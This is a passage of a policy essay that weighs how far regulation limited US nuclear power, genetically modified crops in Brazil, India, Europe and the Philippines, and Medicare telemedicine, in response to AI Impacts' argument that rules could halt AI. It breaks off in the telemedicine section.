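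Heninger's study for AI Impacts argues that opponents of nuclear power could not defeat it in national politics, but that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, kept adding safety rules until new plants cost too much to build. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. In a companion summary, AI Impacts says costs rose tenfold and attributes the whole increase to safety oversight. Costs did rise about that much, but the increase reflects everything that changed in those years, including wages, plant designs and the quality of management.

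### When building stopped

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses US nuclear power to argue that rules could also halt AI. In it, Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023, though he admits in a footnote that this is "not quite fair". Those 45 years run from the start of work on Shearon Harris in North Carolina to the end of work on Vogtle 3 in Georgia. Work on Vogtle 3 began in 2013, so the gap between starts on plants that were later completed was 35 years.

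Utilities also kept finishing older projects. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, begun in 1973, was completed in 2016. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, about a third of the American fleet was under construction in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The supply of nuclear electricity therefore kept growing for years after new projects stopped.

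Orders for new reactors collapsed four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts 41 reactors ordered in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only four in 1975. Utilities placed their last two orders of the period in 1978. The accident can't explain the collapse, but regulation might, because the number of rules was already growing.

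### How much of the cost came from safety rules

The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). An industry group estimated that the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design work.

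Many rules also changed while plants were under construction. If a steel beam is already in place when a new rule requires a pipe to run through it, engineers have to cut and strengthen the beam or move the pipe, and other crews may have to wait. In a 1980 study, site workers reported losing 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and waiting for other crews, and almost 6 to redoing work. Both rule changes and bad management can cause all three problems.

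Some of the rules became stricter because people had learned more about the dangers, so the legal limit on nuclear power was partly a result of discovery. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Plants from the 1960s were therefore cheap partly because they lacked protection that engineers later decided they needed.

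The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 estimate that new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176%, to 2.76 times what it had been. Other factors together would have to multiply the cost by another 3.3 to reach AI Impacts' ninefold increase. Those factors include the rules of the later 1970s, so regulation's full share was probably larger than the 1980 estimate suggests. But the changes required after Three Mile Island added only an estimated 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of materials, though they were much more expensive for plants already under construction.

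*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 items and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase, although the reactor design had not changed. The data came from a government database, whose compilers blamed new safety rules, rework, inflexible quality checks, low morale and managers preoccupied with inspections, but did not say how much each contributed.

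The researchers estimated why the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, became more expensive between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, and another 30% to research and development, mainly design changes. They attributed the remaining 40% or so to work that slowed for other reasons, such as poor supplies of tools.

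The Institute for Progress mistakenly applies the first figure to whole plants between 1976 and 1988. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, and four-fifths of the increase came after 1987. The 30% also leaves out some of what was done for safety. The newer design has a much thicker steel shell, which stands apart from the concrete so that air can cool it in an accident without help from operators. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, also wanted a simpler plant, so we cannot attribute the whole cost of that change to safety.

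The best evidence that rules slowed construction is the timing of the slowdown. Workers installed steel 40% more slowly in 1987 than in 1976, and concrete 50% more slowly, with a steep drop in speed between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. Productivity in nuclear construction fell five to six times as fast as in construction generally. Strict rules made it easy for a project to go wrong, but a capable builder could still avoid the worst delays and costs. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* notes that builders finished St. Lucie 2 in Florida in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt of capacity, while other plants of the period under the same regulator cost more than three times as much.

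| Source | What the estimate covers | Causes of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Whole plants, 1960s to late 1970s | Safety rules, for all of a roughly tenfold rise |
| 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress | Whole plants, late 1960s to mid-1970s | Safety rules, for a rise of 176% |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Whole plants, 1976–1987 | Indirect costs 72%, not divided by cause |
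| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Containment building, 1976–2017 | Safety interference about 30%, design changes about 30%, other slowdowns about 40% |

None of these estimates gives a separate share for delay. Eash-Gates and colleagues use the "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if the builder finished it in one night and paid no interest. This makes plants easier to compare, but leaves out interest, one of the main ways slow construction adds to the cost.

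### France and South Korea

If American rules made plants expensive, plants elsewhere should have stayed cheaper. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tested this in 2016 by collecting overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power.

Data from Lovering and her colleagues show American construction costs rising from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the plants whose construction was interrupted by the Three Mile Island accident. The American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses the same data and finds a much smaller rise in France. In South Korea, costs fell steadily. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

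In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected strongly that overnight costs hide the cost of delays, and that the early reactors, some of them tiny, show little about the large plants of the 1970s. South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell in the modern era, and its figures came from the national nuclear utility and were not independently audited. They also argued that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs.

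The objection about interest is sound, and the South Korean figures deserve caution. The French correction matters less, because adding €10 billion to the reported €73 billion raises the total by only 14%, compared with a tenfold rise in the United States. French costs could have risen faster than reported if most of the missing money went into later plants, but hardly enough to match the American increase.

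The comparison is therefore good evidence that a tenfold rise was avoidable, but weaker evidence that American law caused it, because France and South Korea also organised the work differently. In South Korea, a single utility designs, builds and runs the plants. France also has a national utility, and its government launched a large nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a parliamentary debate. The United States had dozens of utilities, many of them building only one or two reactors. Cheap construction may also have had hidden drawbacks. South Korea's programme stalled in 2013, partly because of a scandal over counterfeit parts. France has since had long delays and cost overruns at Flamanville 3, where new requirements arrived while manufacturers were already making large components.

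### Weak demand and expensive money

American utilities cancelled many reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Energy Information Administration counts 100 cancellations between 1972 and 1982, 52 of them before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, report that 40% of all cancellations from 1960 to 2010 came before the accident. The two figures are consistent if utilities cancelled about 30 more reactors after 1982.

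Until 1973, most regional forecasts put growth in peak electricity demand at 7% a year or more. Then the Arab oil embargo raised fuel prices and slowed the economy, and by 1982 the forecasts had fallen to between 1.8% and 4.2%. A utility with 10,000 megawatts of capacity that expects 7% growth needs about 9,700 more megawatts within ten years. At 3% growth, it needs only 3,400 more. The difference is about six large reactors, which the utility would not need even if safety rules were relaxed.

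Money had also become harder to raise. In 1965 investor-owned utilities got 30% of the capital they needed from outside investors, and by 1980 they got 53%. Interest rates were rising at the same time, which hurt nuclear plants in particular because they take so long to build.

Suppose a utility spends the same amount each year while building a plant. If construction takes five years and the interest rate is 5%, interest adds about 13% to the overnight cost. Twelve years at 5% adds 36%, and five years at 12% adds 34%. Twelve years at 12% adds 113%, far more than the two separate increases combined. If regulators caused the delay and financial markets caused the high rates, much of the extra cost can't be attributed to either one alone.

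The agency's researchers investigated the reasons for the 100 cancellations, and utilities often gave more than one. Lower demand forecasts were cited for 52 reactors, financial constraints for 44, regulatory changes for 38, and another source of power having become cheaper for 18. Most of the answers came from the utilities themselves, which had an incentive to blame something outside their control because state commissions could refuse to let them charge customers for imprudent spending. But they could have blamed federal regulation as easily as weak demand, and they cited demand more often. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also lists slower demand growth first among five causes, followed by financing and then a slow, uncoordinated regulatory system.

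Demand cannot be the whole explanation, because it affects every kind of power station. Between 1972 and 1982, utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units, which together had a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Nuclear plants' size, long construction times and uncertain final cost all made utilities more likely to cancel them, and safety rules made construction longer and the cost more uncertain. The agency concluded that regulation alone was not a sufficient reason to cancel a plant, but could become one by raising costs and lengthening schedules.

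Slower growth in demand probably limited new orders in 1975 more than regulation did, because utilities would not have needed the plants even under lighter rules. Regulation mattered more for plants still under construction in 1979 and for any utility considering an order after that. Such a utility would have had to commit billions of dollars without knowing which rules would apply when the plant was finished.

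### What stopping does to the price

AI Impacts argues that restrictions keep nuclear power expensive by interrupting this kind of learning from experience. A simple example shows how much this could matter if true.

Suppose that each doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost of the next one by 20%. The cost of plant number n, as a share of the cost of the first, is then

0.8^(log₂ n).

If each doubling of the number of plants built cuts the cost of a plant by 20%, the eighth plant costs 51% as much as the first, and the 64th costs 26%. A rule that stops construction after eight plants would therefore leave the technology about twice as expensive as it would have been after 64.

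Suppose that the government then repeals the rule, and that a coal plant of the same output costs 40% as much as the first nuclear plant did. The ninth nuclear plant would cost 49% as much as the first, so nobody would order it, and observers would conclude that cost had been the real limit. But if somebody built the ninth through 17th plants at a loss, the 18th would be cheaper than a coal plant. The losses would total only about 38% of the cost of the first nuclear plant. A single company might still refuse to pay them, because its competitors would also benefit from what it learned.

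This is plausible, but the American record fits it badly. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined 107 plants and found that overnight costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. At that rate, three doublings make a plant about ten times as expensive, whereas in the example above they halve its price. When they looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most, the first plant was the cheapest in three of them, so mixing different designs does not explain the result.

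*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang 2017), which AI Impacts relies on, found that costs fell rapidly with experience until the late 1960s or 1970s and then began to rise. On this view, experience lowered costs until the effect of regulation outweighed it. But much of the early fall may have come from building larger reactors, which cost less per kilowatt than small demonstration ones. Manufacturers also sold some of the first large plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, so the prices that utilities paid in the mid-1960s may have been lower than what the plants cost to build.

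The later rise in costs does not prove that building more plants makes them more expensive, either, because experience, safety rules and interest rates all increased together in the 1970s. If a curve relates cost to experience alone, the effect it shows for experience will include the effects of the other two. Koomey and colleagues suggest another reason to expect little learning, which is that workers assemble each reactor on its own site, whereas factories make solar panels by the million.

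The United States had built about a hundred plants before it stopped, so even if each doubling of that number cut costs by 20%, the next such cut would have required another hundred. The halt probably did more harm through the loss of existing skills and suppliers than through the loss of further learning. Experienced workers retired, and many manufacturers stopped making parts to nuclear standards. The builders of Vogtle 3 and 4 lost six months to wrongly placed reinforcing bars, partly because one contractor was not prepared for nuclear work. At Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed. If regulation contributed to the halt, it also contributed to these costs, and repealing the rules now would not bring the skills back quickly.

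### Looser rules since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to make reactor licensing faster and cheaper. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear power, including one that directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules and decide on applications more quickly.

The NRC has taken time to rewrite its rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal published that summer, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* covers another broad proposal in September. The NRC finalised its first major change to the reactor rules under the order on 22 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The change lets companies support an application with test results from reactors that the energy and defence departments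 have already authorised, but they must still meet all the NRC's safety requirements.

Eight days later the NRC finished a rule on licensing disputes. Newsroom America reports that the rule should settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. In November the NRC limited the work of its independent safety committee mainly to new kinds of reactor and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

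These rules could have had little effect on licences or construction by late 2026. The October rule on test results was not due to take effect until 30 days after publication, so the old version applied to any permit the NRC granted before late November. The executive order may already have sped up reviews by setting deadlines, but faster reviews do not necessarily lead to more reactors. Even in the late 1960s a plant took at least four years to build, so the effect of these rules on completed plants cannot be measured until the 2030s.

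The final rules also deal mostly with the period before construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues found the largest cost increases in engineering, supervision and slow work on site, which quicker hearings will not change. The September proposal also covers oversight, so it might do more if the NRC adopts it.

AI Impacts' own estimates suggest that cheaper construction might not be enough. Heninger starts from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour for nuclear electricity, of which construction accounts for 80%. If American builders could match South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of theirs, the total would fall to

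150 × (0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 4) = $60.

That would be cheaper than power from most coal plants, at $70–160, and replacing coal with nuclear for a fifth of the country's electricity would save about $16 billion a year. But gas costs $40–70, so replacing gas would save almost nothing. Coal, which nuclear power could most easily undercut, fell from 45% of American electricity in 2010 to 20% in 2022, while gas rose from 24% to 40%.

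Replacing that much gas would still benefit society by preventing about 2,000 deaths a year from air pollution and avoiding $20 billion a year in climate damage. A utility earns nothing from these benefits unless the government pays for clean power or taxes pollution. If regulation is still what limits new reactors, utilities should start ordering them without large subsidies soon after the rules are relaxed. If the NRC grants licences quickly but companies don't use them, the limit is cost.

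## Genetically modified crops: bans obeyed and bans ignored

A ban on seeds is harder to enforce than a ban on reactors, because a farmer can plant banned seed without anyone noticing. In 2003 most soybean growers in Brazil's southernmost state were using a modified variety that a court had banned, and cotton growers in western India were buying unapproved modified seed from their neighbours. European farmers faced restrictions that were formally no stricter, but they grew almost no modified crops. American farmers had been growing modified soybeans and cotton since 1996, so a lack of discovery was not what limited adoption in any of these places.

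Two traits account for most of the modified crops that farmers grow. The first is herbicide tolerance. Glyphosate, which the American company Monsanto sold as Roundup, kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to grow. Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans carry a bacterial gene for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. This makes weeding simpler and usually cheaper.

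The other trait is resistance to insects. Bt crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce a protein that poisons certain caterpillars, including the bollworm, the main pest of Indian cotton. Farmers spray less and lose less of the crop, but in a year with few bollworms they may gain very little from paying extra for the seed.

### Soybeans from across the border

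Argentina allowed Roundup Ready soybeans, and the campaign group GRAIN reports that their share of the country's crop rose from 0.8% to 72.6% in the two years to 1998/99. Brazil's biosafety commission approved the same soybeans in September 1998, but Greenpeace and a consumer institute sued. A federal judge banned their planting and sale on 18 June 1999, according to a timeline by Borges (2004), and the case then stalled on appeal.

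Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, bordering Argentina, planted GM soybeans without waiting for the courts. In one district, a group of farmers who had heard of good yields in Argentina went there and brought back seed to test. Dawn's *Brazil farmers make first legal GM soya planting* reports that it spread to practically all of the district's 66,000 hectares of soybeans. A farmer in a press report that IATP republished joked that bags of seed "just fall from trucks". The Christian Science Monitor's *Brazilians boil over ban on altered beans* reported in August 1999 that other farmers bought seed from Argentine door-to-door salesmen.

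Very little seed had to cross the border, because soybeans pollinate themselves and the harvest can serve as next year's seed. In *Genetically Engineered Soybeans*, a report for the US Congress, Schnepf (2003) assumes that a hectare takes 75 kilograms of seed and yields 2.8 tonnes, or 37 times as much. A smuggled 50-pound bag would sow about 0.3 hectares. If the farmer kept the whole crop for seed each year, it would sow 11 hectares in the second year and more than 400 in the third.

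The state government had declared Rio Grande do Sul free of modified crops, and its agriculture secretary expected foreign buyers to pay extra for conventional soybeans. But Schnepf found no premium large enough to match the savings from the new seed.

By 2003 the usual estimate was that 80% of the state's soybeans were Roundup Ready. IPS gives 70% for the previous year, citing the state's association of seed producers. Its members were losing sales to smuggled seed, so they had reason to stress how widely it was used. For Brazil as a whole, the US Department of Agriculture estimated 10–20%, and some traders said 30%.

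These figures imply that the ban worked in most of the country. Rio Grande do Sul grew roughly a fifth of Brazil's soybeans, so 80% of its crop was about 16% of the national crop. If the official American estimate is right, that leaves little modified soy in the other states. Most farmers further north were far from the border, and soybeans bred for Argentina's latitude do poorly in the tropics. Seed companies could have bred the trait into tropical varieties, but they had no legal market for them.

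The federal government relaxed the ban in 2003. China, the largest importer, had refused Brazil's application to export modified soybeans, partly because Brazil did not officially recognise that it grew any. In March a temporary decree allowed farmers to sell the harvest, and a second in September let them plant seed they already had. Schnepf reports that ministers on both sides of the argument agreed that enforcing the ban would have meant burning the crops and jailing growers for one to three years. IPS adds that the vice-president signed the second decree with open reluctance. A biosafety law made the crop permanently legal in 2005.

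### Unapproved cotton in Gujarat

Many Indian farmers began growing modified cotton without knowing it. In June 2001 the seed company Mahyco, Monsanto's Indian partner, asked the national Genetic Engineering Approval Committee to approve its Bt cotton, and the committee told it to repeat the field trials. Bollworms badly damaged Gujarat's cotton that season, but a few fields were unharmed. According to Down To Earth's *Genetic crime*, this made farmers and Mahyco suspicious, and they reported the fields.

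Tests found Monsanto's gene in Navbharat 151, a hybrid that a firm in Ahmedabad was selling as ordinary cotton. In *Unfair ban*, an India Environment Portal interview, the company maintained that it had bred the hybrid conventionally and had not known that the parent plants carried the gene. One grower told Bunsha, in *A can of boll worms*, that a shopkeeper had recommended the seed and he learned from the television news what it was. Such farmers could see how the seed performed before they knew it was genetically modified.

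On 18 October the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee ordered Gujarat to uproot and burn the Bt cotton and compensate the growers. State officials replied that the crop covered nearly 11,000 acres and that farmers had already picked it twice. Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001) reports that on 31 October the committee instead told the state to buy the remaining cotton at the official support price, destroy the seeds and store the fibre.

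The committee approved three Mahyco hybrids on 26 March 2002, the day after a farmers' rally whose organisers threatened civil disobedience. *Epistemic brokerage in the bio-property narrative* (Herring, 2010) calls the approval largely a fait accompli, since two big cotton states had already given in. The approval did not end the illegal trade. *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, 2011) estimated the area planted with each kind of seed.

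| Million hectares of Bt cotton | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved seed | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Unapproved seed | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The second row is a rough estimate based on statements by seed companies and newspapers. It puts the unapproved area in 2005 at about one and a half times the approved area. *Whose Numbers Count?* (Herring 2007) cites an estimate of twice the approved area for that year. It also cites Navbharat sales data that imply nearly three times as many packets of unapproved seed as approved seed, not counting seed that farmers saved. People also had reasons to distort the numbers. In 2002, a Brazilian legislator presenting figures on illegal soybeans warned that someone might be exaggerating them to make the crop's spread look irreversible.

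Ramaswami and colleagues surveyed 160 cotton growers in Gujarat in 2004. Nearly three-quarters grew Bt cotton, and 71% of those planted only unapproved seed. They had heard of it mainly from other farmers, neighbours and friends. Their reasons for choosing it are easy to see:

| Seed | Cost (rupees per acre) | Yield (kg per acre) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional hybrid | 609 | 653 |
| Approved Bt hybrid | 1,489 | 999 |
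| Unapproved Bt hybrid | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| Unapproved, second generation | 492 | 734 |

The last row shows seed saved from a hybrid's harvest. Such seed loses vigour, as hybrid corn does, but it was cheaper than the conventional hybrid and still yielded more. Not all of these gains came from the gene. Bt growers irrigated more of their land, and although the researchers say the differences persisted after they adjusted for land and inputs, the unapproved hybrids may have been better bred for Gujarat. Cotton Grower's *10 Years of Bt in India* describes a group of 25 to 30 farmers who travelled 800 miles to have their seed tested for the gene and did not seem worried that it was unapproved.

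Approved seed overtook unapproved seed in 2006, when state governments roughly halved its price and farmers could choose from many more approved hybrids. So after 2002, price and quality were the main limits on farmers' use of approved seed.

Researchers disagree about whether the authorities could have stopped the illegal trade. In *Stealth seeds*, Herring (2007) argues that farmers in both Brazil and India saved, crossed and exchanged modified seed in ways that companies and states could not control. Ramaswami and colleagues disagree about India. Producing first-generation hybrid cotton requires pollinating flowers by hand, which takes ten times as much labour as growing an ordinary crop, so the trade depended on a limited number of seed growers and dealers whom the police could have raided. They think Gujarat's government held back because the seed was popular and local seed producers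 had political influence.

Their best evidence is that unapproved seed did not spread widely in neighbouring Maharashtra. But Maharashtra is Mahyco's home state and produces no hybrid cotton seed, so it may have had stricter officials, fewer people able to copy the seed, or both. Herring's view is more convincing for Brazilian soybeans, since any grower could multiply the seed.

The same rules restrained companies much more than farmers. Mahyco and Monsanto spent about $1.8 million to get their cotton approved. Bayer spent $4–5 million on a modified mustard, then gave up because the costs continued and approval remained uncertain. Farmers could not grow the mustard illegally, because nobody had sold the seed anywhere.

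### Why the European restrictions held

The European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and 2004, although no law required the halt. In June 1999 several governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. The EU adopted those rules in 2003. A World Trade Organization panel later found that the halt had caused undue delay.

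Approvals since then have been mostly for imports. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, which the EU approved in 1998. Its area peaked at about 150,000 hectares in 2013, less than 2% of the EU's maize, nearly all of it in Spain. In 2015 the EU let member states opt out of growing an approved crop without having to show that it was dangerous, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory.

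Herring cites a count of 196 regions and 4,567 local governments that had already declared themselves free of modified crops by 2009. But Rio Grande do Sul had made such a declaration too, so such declarations don't explain why European farmers complied.

Seed supply partly explains why European farmers obeyed the bans. Maize growers buy hybrid seed every year from established companies, which would risk their whole European business by selling an illegal variety. Europe had no equivalent of Gujarat's underground seed growers. Most European farmers also had less to gain, because the European corn borer, the caterpillar that MON 810 kills, does serious damage only in some areas. Farmers in the affected parts of north-eastern Spain adopted the maize readily.

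Buyers also discouraged the use of modified crops. Supermarkets began to remove modified ingredients from their own brands in 1999, and food that contains more than 0.9% of an approved modified ingredient must carry a label, so grain merchants who sell to food manufacturers have good reason to test deliveries. Czech farmers were free to plant MON 810 and grew several thousand hectares of it in 2008, but they abandoned it within ten years, partly because it was hard to sell. Buyers' resistance depends on labels, however. Europe imports large quantities of modified soybeans as animal feed, and shops sell meat and milk from these animals without a label and with little protest.

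Romania comes closest to a natural experiment. Its farmers grew Roundup Ready soybeans legally until the country joined the EU in January 2007, and by then the crop covered most of its soybean land. The farmers knew the crop's value and could have saved the seed as Brazilians did. Nearly all of them stopped growing it anyway, and many gave up soybeans altogether. EU membership had brought inspections, subsidies that farmers could lose and customers who wanted unmodified soybeans all at once, so we cannot tell which of these was decisive.

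### The new European law on gene editing

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that crops made by new mutagenesis techniques fell under the law on genetically modified organisms. In June 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for some newer techniques, including targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own genes, and cisgenesis, which adds genes from plants it could breed with. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains that the new law creates two categories. Plants whose changes could also have arisen through conventional breeding are in category 1 and are treated like conventional plants after a check. Plants with more complex changes are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels.

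The law will not bring Roundup Ready soybeans or Bt cotton to Europe, because both carry genes from bacteria and so remain under the old rules. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) shows that category 1 excludes any plant edited to tolerate a herbicide or to produce a known insecticide. Farmers in Brazil and India broke the law to grow crops with those traits. Member states may still ban farmers from growing category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either category.

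According to the European Commission, the law applies from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover all these plants until then. The Commission also has to settle the details of how companies prove that a plant belongs in category 1. Opponents think the law goes too far. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, objects instead to what the law leaves out, including farm animals and microorganisms. If the old rules were what kept European farmers from growing edited crops, farmers should start planting them soon after 2028. Supermarkets will find category 1 food harder to refuse, because only the seed will need a special label.

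### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the rice in 2000, and in 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially. The rice had other problems besides the regulators and activists whom supporters often blame for those 21 years.

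The first version of golden rice contained too little beta-carotene, about 1.6 micrograms per gram. A child who ate 150 grams of it (dry weight) a day would have got 240 micrograms. Nutritionists assumed that the body needs 12 micrograms of beta-carotene from vegetables to make one of vitamin A. At that ratio, the rice would have supplied 20 micrograms of vitamin A a day, or 5% of the roughly 400 that a young child needs. At a ratio of 4 to 1, closer to what a later trial in adults found, it would have supplied 15%. In 2005 researchers at Syngenta replaced a daffodil gene with one from maize and raised the beta-carotene content to as much as 37 micrograms per gram.

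Breeding then took years. The International Rice Research Institute, based in the Philippines, crossed the new trait into local varieties, but in field trials the plants yielded less than the originals. Indian researchers later found that the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene involved in normal growth. The institute had to start again with a plant in which the same genes were inserted at a different place in the genome. The institute and its Philippine partner applied for approval of that version in 2017 and received permission to use it as food in 2019 and to plant it in 2021.

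So the formal review of the final version took a little over four of the 21 years. Critics such as the anthropologist Glenn Stone conclude that the rice was not ready and that activists were not to blame for the delay, even though protesters destroyed a trial plot in 2013. Greenpeace and the Philippine farmers' network MASIPAG argue that varied diets and vitamin supplements are safer remedies.

Potrykus blames regulation for much of the delay, and the developers have a better case than the four years suggest. Regulators assess each insertion of the genes separately and require expensive data on it, which encouraged the developers to choose one early and stay with it. Under lighter rules, they could have tested several in the field at once and might have dropped the faulty one sooner. This is plausible, but lighter rules would not have increased the beta-carotene in the first version.

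In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit for Golden Rice, in a case brought by MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others, because it found no scientific consensus that the rice was safe. The ruling stopped commercial planting, which was still on a small scale, and the government agencies responsible for the rice contested it. From then on the law clearly limited adoption, but restoring the permit might not be enough to bring wide use, because the rice benefits the people who eat it and offers growers no higher yield or saving on pesticide.

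That may also be why no underground trade like Gujarat's is known to have followed, although farmers can save the seed as easily as soybean seed. The same ruling covered a Bt aubergine, which does protect the grower's own crop. If farmers defy bans for private gain, they are much more likely to plant the aubergine illegally than the rice.

### When farmers defy a ban

| Case | Enforcement | Gain to the grower | Copying the seed | Buyers |
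|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans, southern Brazil | Weak | Cheaper weeding | Easy | Mostly indifferent |
| Cotton, Gujarat | Weak | Less damage and spraying | Needs skilled seed growers | Mostly indifferent |
| Soybeans, Romania after 2007 | Stronger | Cheaper weeding | Easy | Many refuse |
| Maize, most of the EU | Stronger | Often small | Needs a seed company | Many refuse |
| Golden Rice, Philippines after 2024 | Court order | None visible | Easy | Little tested |

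A ban on a crop seems to hold if growers gain little from breaking it, or if the authorities or buyers can make them lose more than they gain. Growers evade a ban faster when the seed is easy to copy, but the Romanian case suggests that easy copying isn't enough to defeat a ban, and Gujarat's seed growers evaded theirs without it. Enforcement also gets harder with time. Burning 11,000 acres of cotton was too difficult for Gujarat in 2001, and by 2003 Brazil would have had to destroy most of a state's soybeans. A government probably has only the first season or two to stop a crop like this.

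However, a ban that people obey may not be what limits adoption. The ban probably did hold back modified soybeans in tropical Brazil, where they spread quickly once they were legal. In much of Europe, a ban probably wasn't what limited modified maize, because few farmers grew it even where it was legal.

Official statistics make bans look more effective than they are, because they leave out illegal planting. They showed no modified soybeans in Brazil in 2002, when the true share of the soybean crop was probably between a tenth and a fifth. Anyone who used official figures to compare Brazil with Argentina would have concluded that the court had kept modified soybeans out, though they already made up most of the soybean crop in Rio Grande do Sul. A study of Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT would make the same mistake if it ignored the people who got round the block.

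## Telemedicine in the United States: payment rules lifted and restored

The main legal limit on telemedicine, in which a doctor treats a patient at a distance by video or telephone, was refusal to pay for it. Such a refusal is easier to enforce than a ban on a seed, because the government only has to reject the bill rather than find the fields where the seed grows. By 2019 any smartphone could carry a video consultation, but Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, paid for one only under narrow conditions. The government waived most of these conditions in March 2020, and they returned for six weeks in autumn 2025.

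### What Medicare paid for before 2020

KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) explains that Medicare generally covered telehealth only for patients who were in a rural area and travelled to an approved site, such as a clinic, for the video visit. Telephone calls did not count, and Better Medicare Alliance (2020) lists only 103 billing codes that qualified. A housebound patient in Chicago therefore got no coverage for a video visit, and one in rural Nebraska still had to leave home for it. Congress relaxed the rules for addiction treatment in 2018, though, and the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage, an alternative to traditional Medicare, could cover more telehealth.

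State law added another limit, because a doctor must usually be licensed in the state where the patient is during the call. Span (2026), in *Telehealth Is a Boon for Older Patients*, describes Christine Strobert, a 75-year-old in Watertown, New York, who went to Boston for radiation treatment of a rare tumour. She sees her physical therapist by video every week but has to travel six and a half hours to Boston for check-ups, because her cancer doctor would risk his licence by discussing her scans by video.

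Such cases are serious for the patients, but licensing probably had a modest effect on total telemedicine use. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?*, a review of state laws, reports that cancer patients used telemedicine for 14.9% of visits in states that restricted care across their borders and 17.8% in states that did not. Another review, *From Expansion to Expiration*, finds that out-of-state patients had 10% lower odds of a telemedicine visit after pandemic waivers expired. But their odds of an in-person visit were 27% lower, so something besides the telemedicine rules must have changed.

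### The rise in 2020 and the decline that followed

From March 2020 Medicare paid for telemedicine wherever the patient was, including at home. MedPAC's *Telehealth in Medicare after the coronavirus public health emergency* (2021) counts more than 140 services added to Medicare's telemedicine coverage, some of which doctors could provide by telephone. Medicare also began to pay as much for a remote visit as for one in person.

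Telemedicine use rose within weeks, but the size of the increase depends on what researchers count. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) gives telemedicine's share of Medicare outpatient visits. *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024* gives its share of visits by younger as well as older patients. KFF gives the share of Medicare patients who used telemedicine at least once in a quarter, counting only patients who received a service that Medicare covers by telemedicine.

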